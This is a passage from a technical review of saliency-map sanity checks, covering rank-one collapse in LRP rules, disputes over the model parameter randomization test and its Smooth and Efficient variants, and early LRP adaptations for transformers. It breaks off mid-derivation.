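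Deep Taylor Decomposition derives LRP rules theoretically, and some of its rules for the input layer also produce only non-negative shares. The theorem does not cover PatternAttribution, which multiplies each weight by an estimate of the direction in which the real signal varies. Sixt and colleagues have only measurements for this method, made with one set of estimates. The theorem also does not cover Guided Backpropagation or the related methods Deconvolution and RectGrad, because they discard negative or small gradients during the backward pass, which is therefore not a plain product of matrices.

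Sixt and colleagues also corrected a result from 2018. Their Guided Backpropagation maps differed from the published ones, and they confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the cascade reached the early layers. Guided Backpropagation still fails the test because its maps stay the same when the last layers are randomized. But its most striking failure, an unchanged map from a fully randomized network, was at least partly caused by the bug.

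Sixt and colleagues suggest why people kept using these maps even though they do not distinguish a cat from a dog. Nobody knows what the correct map is, so a strange one is easy to blame on the network. They also point out that most images in the standard data sets show one kind of object, so a map that highlights the object looks right for the predicted class, whatever method produced it. The collapse may not matter much for some uses. They mention heatmaps of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features already predict the disease and the scan contains no competing object.

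### Rules with negative shares

The unstabilized formula escapes the collapse because its denominators cancel. Write $z_k$ for the sum of the contributions to neuron $k$. The formula from the general rule, divided by the input $x_j$, becomes

$$\frac{R_j}{x_j} = \sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{R_k}{z_k}$$

If neuron $k$ is an active ReLU, $z_k$ is also its output, so the fraction on the right is the fraction on the left one layer up. (An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the layer above and so receives no relevance.) This fraction therefore passes from layer to layer exactly as a gradient does, multiplied by the weights and summed. It is 1 at the output and $\partial S/\partial x_j$ at the pixels, so $R_j$ is the gradient times the input. Sixt and colleagues therefore classify this version of LRP, which they call LRP-z, as a gradient method. Under the z+ rule, the denominator is the sum of only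 the positive contributions. For the neuron with contributions 3, 2 and −4, the denominator is 5 but the output is 1, so the two do not cancel.

Negative shares alone do not guarantee that a map depends on the later layers. The matrix with columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.8, 1.8) also conserves relevance, but its second eigenvalue is 2.3, so the difference between the maps for "cat" and "dog" grows at every layer and reaches $2.3^5$, about 64, after five. The maps are then (25.4, −24.4) and (−39.0, 40.0). Scaling each to lie between −1 and 1, as in the randomization test, gives (1, −0.96) and (−0.97, 1). These have nearly the same pattern apart from the sign, because the product of the five matrices also approaches rank one once we divide out its growth.

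This is partly because the example is small. Two maps with only two entries and the same total can differ only in the direction (1, −1). Maps with thousands of pixels can differ in thousands of directions, and layers with different signed weights stretch different ones. For independent normally distributed weights, the number of layers needed before one direction dominates is roughly proportional to the layer width, so the collapse hardly begins for a gradient in a network of ordinary depth.

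The alpha-beta rules are in between. Suppose a layer has $n$ inputs with equal activations and $n$ neurons with independent, normally distributed weights. From the variance of the shares, one can estimate that each layer multiplies the difference between two relevance vectors by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi(\alpha^2+\beta^2)}{n}}$$

For $n = 256$, this gives 0.11 for the z+ rule, 0.25 for α = 2 and β = 1, and 0.71 for α = 5 and β = 4. It passes 1 at about α = 7. The estimate is crude because trained weights are not independent, but the order of the values agrees with the measurements of Sixt and colleagues. It also suggests why the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 collapses despite having negative shares. In a wide layer, the many positive and negative shares average out, leaving only the conserved total. Larger α and β prevent this, but Sixt and colleagues found that they also make the maps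 rather noisy.

DeepLIFT, the other method that did not collapse, tracks positive and negative relevance separately but mixes them at each linear layer. An input's positive relevance comes partly from positive relevance in the layer above, through positive weights, and partly from negative relevance in that layer, through negative weights. To check that this mixing prevents the collapse, Sixt and colleagues removed it, passing positive relevance only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. This leaves two separate chains that behave like non-negative ones, and the altered DeepLIFT collapsed about as fast as the z+ rule. They conclude that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding the problem, but the experiment supports the narrower claim that negative relevance has to be able to turn into positive relevance and back.

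### Mixtures of rules

People rarely use the z+ rule in every layer. Sixt and colleagues also tested two combinations of rules similar to that of Samek and colleagues. Both used the unstabilized formula in the fully connected layers. In the convolutional layers, one used the z+ rule and the other used the rule with α = 2 and β = 1.

On VGG-16, randomizing the upper layers changed the maps of both mixtures, mostly by making some regions of the image stronger and others weaker. The fine structure within each region stayed the same. We would expect this from a collapse within each position, because the three fully connected layers can set how much relevance each region gets, but the convolutional layers determine which details the map highlights there.

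The mixtures did worse on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, placed after a step that averages each feature map over the whole image. As relevance moves backward from the class score, this step gives every position the same relevance vector. The z+ rule is then applied from a 7-by-7 grid, where the collapse spreads across the image quickly. How well the mixtures work therefore depends on the architecture, and testing them only on VGG-16 would have made them look safer than they are.

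Two other remedies subtract one relevance map from another. Contrastive LRP computes a z+ map for the class in question and another for all the other classes, scales both to the same total, and keeps the positive part of the difference. In the two-neuron example, the maps after five layers are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), and the subtraction leaves about (0.002, −0.002). The result depends on the class, but only by magnifying the small difference left by a nearly collapsed chain. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation subtracts in the last layer, which introduces negative entries there but leaves the chain below it non-negative. Sixt and colleagues argue that neither method fixes the underlying problem, because the maps would become insensitive to the class again if the network had more fully connected layers below the subtraction.

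### Bounds that do not depend on the weights

Binder and colleagues offer a different explanation for the weak reaction to randomized upper layers. Their main results are limits on how large the values in a map can get. For a network of $n$ layers, with starting weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, they show that the values under the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$ lie within a range of width

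$$2^{n-1}(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)^{n-1} \quad \text{for } \beta > 0, \qquad 1 \quad \text{for } \beta = 0$$

This formula contains no weights. The corresponding bound for a gradient multiplies the norms of all the weight matrices, so larger weights allow a larger gradient. Binder and colleagues write that their finding explains LRP's low sensitivity to top-down randomization.

This bound can be only part of the explanation, because limiting the values does not fix their pattern. Consider the matrix with columns (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two neurons. Its entries lie between 0 and 1 and its columns sum to 1, so it satisfies the bound for β = 0. Yet the maps for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), or the reverse, however many layers there are. They do not collapse, because the two columns share no input. The bound also becomes very loose when β is above zero. With β = 1 and 16 layers,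 it allows a range of about 3.2 billion, which is too wide to explain the clear collapse that Sixt and colleagues measured for this rule on VGG-16.

Binder and colleagues separate the size of the maps from their pattern, although their experiments vary the input rather than the weights. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they averaged the maps for two sets of 25 noisy copies and measured the distance between the two averages. They then divided the median distance for the squared gradient by the median distance for each LRP rule, so a ratio above 1 means that the LRP maps vary less. In a second version, they scaled every average to the same length before measuring the distance. They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, and a small vision transformer, Swin-V2-Tiny.

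| Network | LRP rule | Ratio, original size | Ratio, same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | z+ | 447 | 2.2 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | z+ | 2,378 | 3.3 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | z+ | 14,156 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Gamma, γ = 1,000 | 438 | 2.2 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | Gamma, γ = 1,000 | 2,218 | 3.3 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | Gamma, γ = 1,000 | 1,235 | 0.4 |

Scaling the maps to the same length removes almost all of the advantage in the first column of ratios. On the transformer, the gamma rule then varies more than the gradient does. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover scaled maps, but an explanation has to cover them, because randomization tests compare either scaled maps or rankings that ignore scale. The remaining factor of 2 or 3 for the z+ rule is consistent with a collapse, though it could have other causes. The paper does not include a randomization experiment of its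 own.

The gamma rule is important here because people use it on transformers. It approaches the z+ rule as γ grows, and the neuron with contributions 3, 2 and −4 shows how quickly:

| γ | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.67 | 1.11 | −1.78 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| z+ rule | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

With γ = 100, the two rules are practically the same for this neuron, so we should expect the same collapse. With γ = 0.25, a typical choice for images, the shares are still far from those of the z+ rule. The bound for the gamma rule requires that γ be above 1 and that, in every neuron with some positive contribution, the negative contributions add up to less than $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the positive ones. Binder and colleagues used γ = 100 and γ = 1,000 in their experiments but did not check whether this condition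 held. Sixt and colleagues did not test the gamma rule. The two papers therefore don't establish how strongly the rule collapses at the small values of γ that people often use.

### A network rewritten with non-negative weights

A newer method brings the collapse back by changing the network instead of the rule. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a trained ReLU network $f$ as a difference $g - h$ of two networks whose weights are all non-negative. They split each weight matrix into its positive and negative parts and use the identity

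$$\max(a-b,\,0) = \max(a,b) - b$$

to carry the two parts separately through each ReLU. The outputs stay exactly the same. Their method SplitLRP then applies the epsilon rule to the rewritten network, starting from the class score in $g$.

On the original network, the epsilon rule is close to gradient times input and does not collapse. The rewritten network has no negative weights, so if its activations are also nonnegative, no contribution is negative and the epsilon rule gives the same shares as the z+ rule. Under the same LRP rule, two networks that compute the same function can therefore get maps with very different sensitivity to the later layers. This violates implementation invariance in the same way as the earlier example with $h_1 - h_2$, but on a full-size classifier.

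Zimmermann and Loho replaced the weights of the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 with Gaussian noise and compared the maps before and after on 566 test images. The SplitLRP rows cover four versions that differ in the layer where they take the map and in how they treat pooling. Values near 1 mean the map did not change.

| Method | HOG | Spearman, signed | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
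| Deconvolution | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

By rank correlation and HOG, SplitLRP ignores the three randomized layers almost completely. By SSIM, however, DeepLIFT and gradient times input change less than SplitLRP. A change of scale could explain this. Without the small constants in the SSIM formula, the SSIM between a map and the same map multiplied by $s$ is about $\left(2s/(1+s^2)\right)^2$, which is 0.5 for $s = 0.41$. Such a change would not affect rank correlation or the ordinary correlation between HOG features. Randomizing the weights changes the class score, and SplitLRP conserves that score, so the total relevance changes too. If Zimmermann and Loho compared the maps without scaling them first, an SSIM of about 0.5 would fit a collapsed chain, in which the later layers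 affect only the size of the map.

Collapse explains the result more directly than exploding gradients, the cause Zimmermann and Loho propose. They argue that products of non-negative weights become very large and make changes in the last layers insignificant. However, large numbers alone would not preserve a pattern, and SplitLRP rescales the relevance at every layer. Collapse also fits their observation that the maps taken closest to the randomized layers changed slightly more than the others, since fewer matrices lie between those maps and the random weights.

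They report that their two other methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, depend exceptionally strongly on the learned weights. Both use gradients of the rewritten network, with a correction that subtracts part of the growth at each layer. The reported numbers support this claim less clearly. The Spearman correlations for the two methods range from 0.10 to 0.73, all above the 0.08 for gradient times input, and on HOG both methods changed much less than gradient times input did. They generally score lower than the standard methods only on SSIM. The correction still seems to matter, because both methods use the same non-negative weights as SplitLRP but react far more to randomization.

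A map can ignore the last layers and still do well on a faithfulness test. Zimmermann and Loho also ran pixel flipping on the highest-scoring fifth of the pixels and measured the area under the curve of the score's drop, where larger is better. On VGG-16, the best version of SplitLRP reached 2.29, against 2.26 for the ordinary gamma rule with γ = 0.25 and 1.59 for random maps. Removing the main object from a photograph lowers the predicted class's score, and a map can highlight that object without using the last layers. LRP's defenders use this kind of evidence to argue that the randomization test is at fault. But on ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, SplitLRP scored only 0.70, below both random maps at 1.07 and the gamma rule at 1.74.

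## The objections to the test, and two repaired versions

A map that ignores a network's last layers can still do well on a faithfulness test, as SplitLRP's maps did on VGG-16. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (CVPR 2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues found a similar mismatch for widely used methods and attributed it to the randomization test. Most of them had helped introduce LRP in 2015, and Binder later worked with other co-authors on the bounds that contain no weights.

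### Two rankings that disagree

Binder and colleagues compared the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants on three convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). The appendix to their 2022 preprint gives the procedure. For the randomization test, they reset the output layer, then worked down through the network in blocks, measuring SSIM at each step and averaging over 1,000 validation images. For faithfulness, they picked the 30 square regions of each image with the highest average attribution score, each 8 or 15 pixels wide. They replaced these one after another with the same regions from a blurred copy and tracked the softmax score, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful.

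The two tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders. Guided Backpropagation and the LRP variants changed little under randomization, which counts against them on that test, yet they clearly beat the three gradient-based methods at finding regions that mattered. The pattern holds on all three networks, though Binder and colleagues show it in curves rather than a table of scores.

We can't tell from the disagreement alone which test is wrong. The blurring test averages scores over a region, so a map with heavy pixel-level noise does badly on it, and it doesn't measure whether the map would differ for another class. Binder and colleagues accept that blurred images are partly implausible and that altering the images differently would give different results. They argue that a faithfulness test at least concerns the trained network that somebody will use, and they see no practical situation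 that a half-random network represents.

### Noisy maps score well

Their first argument concerns the similarity measure. Within one window, SSIM compares maps $A$ and $B$ as

$$\frac{C_1 + 2m_Am_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{C_2 + 2c}{C_2 + V_A + V_B}$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the means of the two maps, $V_A$ and $V_B$ their variances, $c$ their covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants. If the covariance is not negative, the absolute value is smallest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most $C_2/(C_2+V_A+V_B)$, which is close to zero for any map with much variation. Random numbers have zero covariance, so they get close to the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove the same for Spearman correlation.

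Noise also lowers the similarity of maps that do contain information. Suppose a map is a signal with variance $V_s$ plus noise with variance $V_n$, the noise is unrelated between the trained and the randomized network, and the two signals correlate at $r$. The maps then correlate at

$$r\,\frac{V_s}{V_s+V_n}$$

If a method's signal barely changes under randomization ($r = 0.8$) but its noise has four times the variance of the signal, its correlation is 0.16. A noise-free method whose signal changes much more ($r = 0.5$) gets a correlation of 0.5 and looks worse.

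Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so quickly between neighbouring inputs that their statistics resemble noise, an effect known as gradient shattering. The gradient still describes exactly how the output responds to infinitesimal changes to the pixels, but it gives little information about the larger changes that the faithfulness test measures, such as blurring a region.

Binder and colleagues also tried mean squared error, after scaling each map so that its average squared score was 1. (Adebayo and colleagues had scaled by the extreme values, which can depend on a single pixel.) Two unrelated maps with mean zero then have an error of 2 on average, and the errors for gradient and Integrated Gradients were close to 2. Binder and colleagues find this suspicious, but a noise-free method whose signal changed completely would give the same result, and the test can't distinguish it from a noisy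 one.

Noise can only help a method pass the test, so this argument doesn't explain why a map would stay the same under randomization.

### What survives below the random layers

The second argument concerns a network $f(x) = g(\phi(x), \theta)$, where $\phi$ is the part that is still trained and $g$ is the part above it, with random weights $\theta$. If $\phi$ does not depend on some pixel, $f$ can't depend on it either, whatever $\theta$ is. A faithful method should therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization, and these shared zeros make the two saliency maps more similar.

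Binder and colleagues demonstrated this on VGG-16 by randomizing everything above layer 12, using five random draws. They computed LRP maps with the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, lowering γ from 1 to 0.01 across them, and with the unstabilized formula in the fully connected layers. For a photograph of a man holding a fish, the lake, the grass and the skin stayed irrelevant, while the face, the hat and the outline of the fish stayed prominent. Propagating the summed activations of layer 12 back to the pixels, without any class score, separated relevant from irrelevant areas in a similar way.

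Residual connections preserve even more. In ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer in the last block and compared the 1,000 class scores before and after. The scores remained clearly correlated, because the residual path carried most of the signal around the random layer. The LRP map barely changed either. When they split it by path, the part that went through the residual connection stayed practically the same, and the part that went through the random weights changed strongly but was smaller. If we approximate the layers above as linear, the output is a sum

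$$\hat f(x;\theta) = A(x;\theta) + B(x)$$

and randomization changes only $A$. A faithful map has to keep the contribution of $B$.

However, this experiment kept the trained output layer, so it supports a lenient reading of the independent test. The first step of the cascade removes the old class scores, even if the residual path still carries the old features.

The remaining part of the argument applies to any ReLU network and concerns the sizes of activations. Suppose the last trained layer has four channels, each responding to a different part of the image, with activations 10, 1, 1 and 1. The score is a weighted sum, so the exact contribution of each channel is its activation times its weight. Here is one set of trained weights and three sets of random ones, with the cosine similarity between each set of contributions and the trained one:

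| Weights | Contributions | Cosine, signed | Cosine, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained: 0.5, −1, 0.8, 0.3 | 5, −1, 0.8, 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Random: 0.8, −0.3, 1.2, −0.6 | 8, −0.3, 1.2, −0.6 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Random: −0.4, −0.9, 1.1, 0.2 | −4, −0.9, 1.1, 0.2 | −0.83 | 0.99 |
| Random: 0.05, 1.3, −0.7, 0.4 | 0.5, 1.3, −0.7, 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The large channel dominates in two of the three random draws, although the random weights contain no information about the task. Binder and colleagues give the general probability for weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Let $n_L$ channels have activations at least $K$ times as large as those of $n_S$ other channels. If the large channels contribute a positive amount, the chance that the small ones together match or exceed it is at most

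$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{n_S/n_L}}\right)$$

With $K = 10$, $n_L = 1$ and $n_S = 3$, this is about 5 percent. If the next layer has ReLU units with random weights, the large channel contributes positively to about 95 percent of the active ones, since a large negative contribution would usually have switched them off. Relevance passed down from those units therefore tends to reach the same part of the image as before.

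The advantage shrinks as the number of small channels grows. With 100 of them the chance is 25 percent, the same as if there were only one other channel and the large one had no advantage over it. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the activations of their three trained networks and found them low. But they compared the largest 5 to 15 percent of activations with the smallest 10 to 50 percent. This leaves out at least 35 percent of activations, which together could outweigh the largest.

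The argument also explains less than Binder and colleagues need. It concerns the forward pass, and they show that its step from activations to scores holds for gradient times input as well as for the alpha-beta rules. It can therefore explain why some structure remains in both kinds of map, but not why the z+ map changes so much less. That difference has to come from the backward pass through the trained layers, where, under the z+ rule, rank-one collapse removes most of what the upper layers contributed.

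### Why a faithful map should still change

A defender of the test can accept all of this and still argue that a faithful map should change because the function has changed, regardless of what survives in the layers below. Once the output layer is random, the score labelled "cat" is a random mixture of features. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tracked accuracy during the cascade on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to about 0.001, chance for 1,000 classes, as soon as they randomized the first layer.

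In a photograph of a cat and a dog by a lake, the lake may well stay irrelevant after randomization, as Binder and colleagues say. But the trained "cat" score depends on the cat in a way that a random score does not, so the balance between the two animals and some of the signs should change. A map that highlights both animals equally before and after randomization was probably already wrong about the trained network. A sign also changes in the small case above, where all contributions are exact. In the second random draw, the large channel goes from supporting the score to opposing it. Only the signed cosine shows this, and Binder and colleagues themselves recommend signed scores.

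The best evidence for the test's defenders comes from trained networks with no randomized weights. Sixt and colleagues computed the z+ map for a different class and got nearly the same map. Changing the class amounts to swapping one row of trained output weights for another, so neither the objection that a randomized network is implausible nor the one about noise applies.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues agree with Adebayo and colleagues that changing the parameters should change the map, but they object to ranking methods by how similar the maps are before and after randomization. They want the test to check only whether randomization has an effect. They are right about ranking, because a lower similarity may come from noise, and beyond some point there is no reason to want more change.

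A yes or no answer still needs a threshold, and nobody in this dispute has derived one. The z+ maps that Sixt and colleagues computed for two different classes differed slightly, which is strictly an effect, but the difference is of no use to anyone looking at the maps. The right threshold depends on how much of the score the surviving features determine, which varies with the image and the architecture. Binder and colleagues suggest measuring change only at pixels to which the trained lower part of the network responds, and leaving out what passes through the residual connections. They admit that such refinements have to fit the individual architecture, so the test would no longer be universal.

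### The choice of task

A map may also stay the same because of the task the network learned. Yona and Greenfeld point out that in an MNIST image the digit is the only object, so a correct map for a trained classifier highlights the digit. A random network that represents the image reasonably well may respond mostly to the digit too. The two maps then agree even if the saliency method works correctly. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object that matches the label, may have the same problem.

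They describe this with a causal graph. The task determines which images the network sees and which weights it learns, and both affect the map. They call the task a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the effect, and they propose averaging the change in the map over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

$S(x;M_t)$ is the map for image $x$ and a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. "Confounder" is a loose term here, because the comparison holds the image fixed and the task therefore cannot affect the map through the image. Training on different tasks still changes the map by different amounts, which is a good reason not to generalize from one task.

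Their first experiment adds a second task to ordinary digit recognition. They deleted the bottom half of each image with probability 1/2 and trained a network to tell whether an image was intact. If both tasks are equally likely in advance, an intact digit comes from ordinary MNIST with probability 2/3 and from the new task with probability 1/3. For Guided Backpropagation, the term for ordinary MNIST is roughly zero, as in 2018, but the term for the new task is clearly not, so the average isn't zero either.

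In the other experiments, the task design determines the correct map. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST digits and trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, each with 99 percent accuracy. In another, they paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to classify whichever picture came from a fixed group of five classes, with about 77 percent accuracy. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks. They highlighted both pictures for a ResNet-18 with random weights and for a pretrained one without the fine-tuning.

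These results show that Guided Backpropagation depends on the weights for some tasks, but not that it depends on the later layers. Yona and Greenfeld never compared a trained network with a copy in which only the later layers were random, and they judged example maps by eye. In the paired task, five of the ten classes never determine the label, so the network could learn to suppress their features early on. If it did, a method that ignores the last layers would still highlight the espresso. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has to keep the features of both cat and dog until the end, and Sixt and colleagues found the failure in such classifiers. Yona and Greenfeld did not test LRP.

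They do not reject the principle of the test, but conclude that it may be too weak to be useful, since on their tasks it gives no reason to prefer one of the two methods. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly concludes that a failure shows only that, for some combinations of method and task, the network's built-in biases are enough to produce maps that look like explanations. This fairly limits the 2018 verdict, but the failure still matters to anyone whose own method and task are one of those combinations.

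### Smooth MPRT

Hedström and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues, set out to repair the test. They call it the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT), and had introduced both of their versions in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*. Smooth MPRT deals with noise. It adds random noise to the input $N$ times, averages the maps of the copies for each network, and only then compares the two averages:

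$$\hat q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_i,\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat e_{l,i}\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the map of the trained network for the $i$-th noisy copy, $\hat e_{l,i}$ is the map after randomization up to layer $l$, and $\rho$ is the similarity measure (SSIM in their experiments). If the noise in the maps is independent between copies, averaging divides its variance by $N$. With $N = 50$, the correlation for the method with $r = 0.8$ from the earlier example would rise from 0.16 to 0.74, which shows how little the method's signal reacted to randomization. Results changed little beyond 50 copies, so Hedström and colleagues recommend using 50.

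They tested it on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with 1,000 ImageNet images. As Binder and colleagues would predict, the gradient and SmoothGrad looked worse after averaging, and the z+ rule and Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap between methods.

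Hedström and colleagues also reversed the cascade for this experiment, randomizing from the input toward the output, as Binder and colleagues had suggested. This destroys the features that would otherwise survive. In a separate comparison of the two orders, every method reacted more strongly to the reversed cascade, and the z+ rule and Guided Backpropagation no longer seemed almost unaffected. Hedström and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the reversed order.

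However, the reversed cascade removes the condition that made those methods fail. A collapsed map still depends on the layers near the input, so it should change as soon as those layers become random. The z+ rule should therefore do well in the reversed cascade even if its map has collapsed, so a good result doesn't show whether the map depends on the later layers.

Smooth MPRT has other drawbacks. It needs 50 times as many maps, and the user has to choose the noise level. It hardly distinguishes SmoothGrad from the plain gradient, since it smooths both. If users see a method's unsmoothed maps, a score based on smoothed maps may overrate or underrate the method.

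### Efficient MPRT

The other version drops the comparison of two maps. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

$$\hat q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^B p_i \log p_i$$

To compute the entropy $\xi$, one sorts a map's scores into $B$ bins by value, and $p_i is the fraction in bin $i$. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins. They expect a faithful map's entropy to rise when the network is randomized, because a random network's outputs are more uncertain than a trained one's, so a larger rise is better.

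Suppose a map has ten pixels. Before randomization, eight share a bin and the other two have a bin each, so the entropy is 0.64. Afterwards, four bins hold 4, 3, 2 and 1 pixels, and the entropy is 1.28. The score is about 1 because the entropy doubled. A method that returns random numbers has high entropy both times and scores about zero, so it can't pass by being noisy. In the experiments, the random method did worse on this test than on the original.

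But entropy ignores where the scores are. If randomization moved the highlighted area from the cat to the lake, the histogram could stay the same and the method would score zero, although its map had changed completely. A map could also keep the same ranking of pixels and gain entropy because its scores spread out more evenly. The expected link between an uncertain output and a complex map is also only an assumption. Efficient MPRT uses only a fully random network, so it can't detect a method that ignores the later layers, for the same reason that the reversed cascade can't.

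Hedström and colleagues ran it on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with 300 ImageNet images, and on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They compared ten saliency methods and random attribution. Two of the methods were LRP rules, each applied to every layer: the epsilon rule with ε = 0.000001, and the z+ rule. They did not test the gamma rule, any mixture of rules, or any transformer. Binder and colleagues and Yona and Greenfeld did not test transformers either.

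The methods' ranks changed a lot between the original and the Efficient version, and no method came out best in every setting. Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the order from 2018. The epsilon rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad scored slightly below random attribution in some settings. Random attribution scores about zero, so a lower score means only that the entropy stayed level or fell. Insensitivity to the weights is an unlikely cause of the epsilon rule's low scores, because the rule is nearly gradient times input, whose signed scores change as soon as the top layers are randomized.

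To check whether their versions are more reliable, Hedström and colleagues used a score that averages four criteria. It is high if a test's results and rankings stay stable under small disturbances of the input or model and change under large ones, with 1 as the best value. They computed it for four groups of methods on each of the four pairs of network and data set. These are the averages over the four pairs:

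| Methods in the group | Original | Smooth | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Absolute gradient, z+ rule, gradient times input | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Gradient, Grad-CAM, epsilon rule, Guided Backpropagation | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Guided Backpropagation, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM, epsilon rule, absolute gradient | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

GradientSHAP is a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses randomly sampled baselines. In each of the 16 combinations, one of the two new versions did best, but each new version did worse than the original test in four. For Smooth MPRT, these were the four that included the z+ rule. Many of the differences are within one standard deviation, and a stable test can still measure the wrong thing. Hedström and colleagues conclude that every method they tested passes the yes-or-no version of the test, and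 that no single measure is enough to judge a method.

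## How relevance propagation was adapted to transformers

The LRP rules described so far distribute relevance among the terms of a sum. A transformer block also divides by a standard deviation, applies a softmax, and multiplies attention weights by values. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) presents an early adaptation of LRP that scores attention heads. This method stops propagating relevance at the layer that contains the heads, so it gives no attribution map for the input tokens.

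*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) proposed CP-LRP, which carries relevance back to the tokens by holding the attention weights fixed and sending all relevance through the value vectors. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) also sends relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys. Both methods keep the earlier LRP rules for ordinary linear layers, so how their maps change when weights are randomized depends on those rules as well as the new ones.

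### Where the older rules lose or double relevance

LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a token's vector and divides the result by $\sqrt{\text{Var}+\delta}$, where Var is the variance of the entries and $\delta$ is a small constant, often a millionth. Doubling the vector hardly changes the output, because the standard deviation doubles too. The gradient in that direction is therefore almost zero, and gradient times input leaves the entries with only a fraction

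$$\frac{\delta}{\text{Var}+\delta}$$

of the relevance they should share. With a variance of 1, this is about one millionth. The rest goes to a constant term that belongs to no input.

The softmax has a constant term as well. Its inputs are the logits, the scaled products of queries and keys. If all $N$ logits are zero, each output is still $1/N$, so part of every attention weight doesn't come from the logits. Some early versions of LRP enforced conservation by passing each weight's relevance unchanged to its own logit, and others spread the constant part evenly over the logits. Achtibat and colleagues show that both choices can produce extremely large relevance values in the next step. Suppose a logit is 0 because two products, 1 and −1, cancel. If it receives relevance 0.5, the epsilon rule divides by ε = 0.000001 and gives the products relevances of 500,000 and −500,000.

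The same thing happens in practice. Achtibat and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, how high an expedition climbed on Mount Everest, and computed maps for its answer. With either of the older softmax rules, relevances reached about $10^{15}$ in size and the heatmaps resembled random noise. With CP-LRP and AttnLRP they stayed between −4 and 4. (The noisy maps would probably do well on a randomization test.)

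For the product of attention weights and values, the epsilon rule can instead produce too much relevance. It can treat the attention weights as fixed and give all the relevance to the values, or treat the values as fixed and give all of it to the attention weights. Doing both doubles the total, just as gradient times input gave $x_1x_2$ a total of 2 at (1, 1), where the product is 1.

### Backward through one block

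Suppose relevance arrives at the output $O = AV$ of an attention head. $A_{ji}$ is the weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$, $V_{ip}$ is entry $p$ of token $i$'s value, and $R(O_{jp})$ is the relevance of entry $p$ of the output for token $j$. The formulas below leave out the stabilizer ε. CP-LRP uses the general LRP formula, with the attention weights as if they were ordinary fixed weights:

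$$R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

The attention weights, queries and keys get nothing. AttnLRP gives half of each product's relevance to each factor:

$$R(V_{ip}) = \frac12\sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(A_{ji}) = \frac12\sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the amount it contributes, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. A product is zero if either factor is zero, so the two factors are interchangeable and must get the same share.

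AttnLRP then takes the relevance of the attention weights through the softmax to the logits $Z$:

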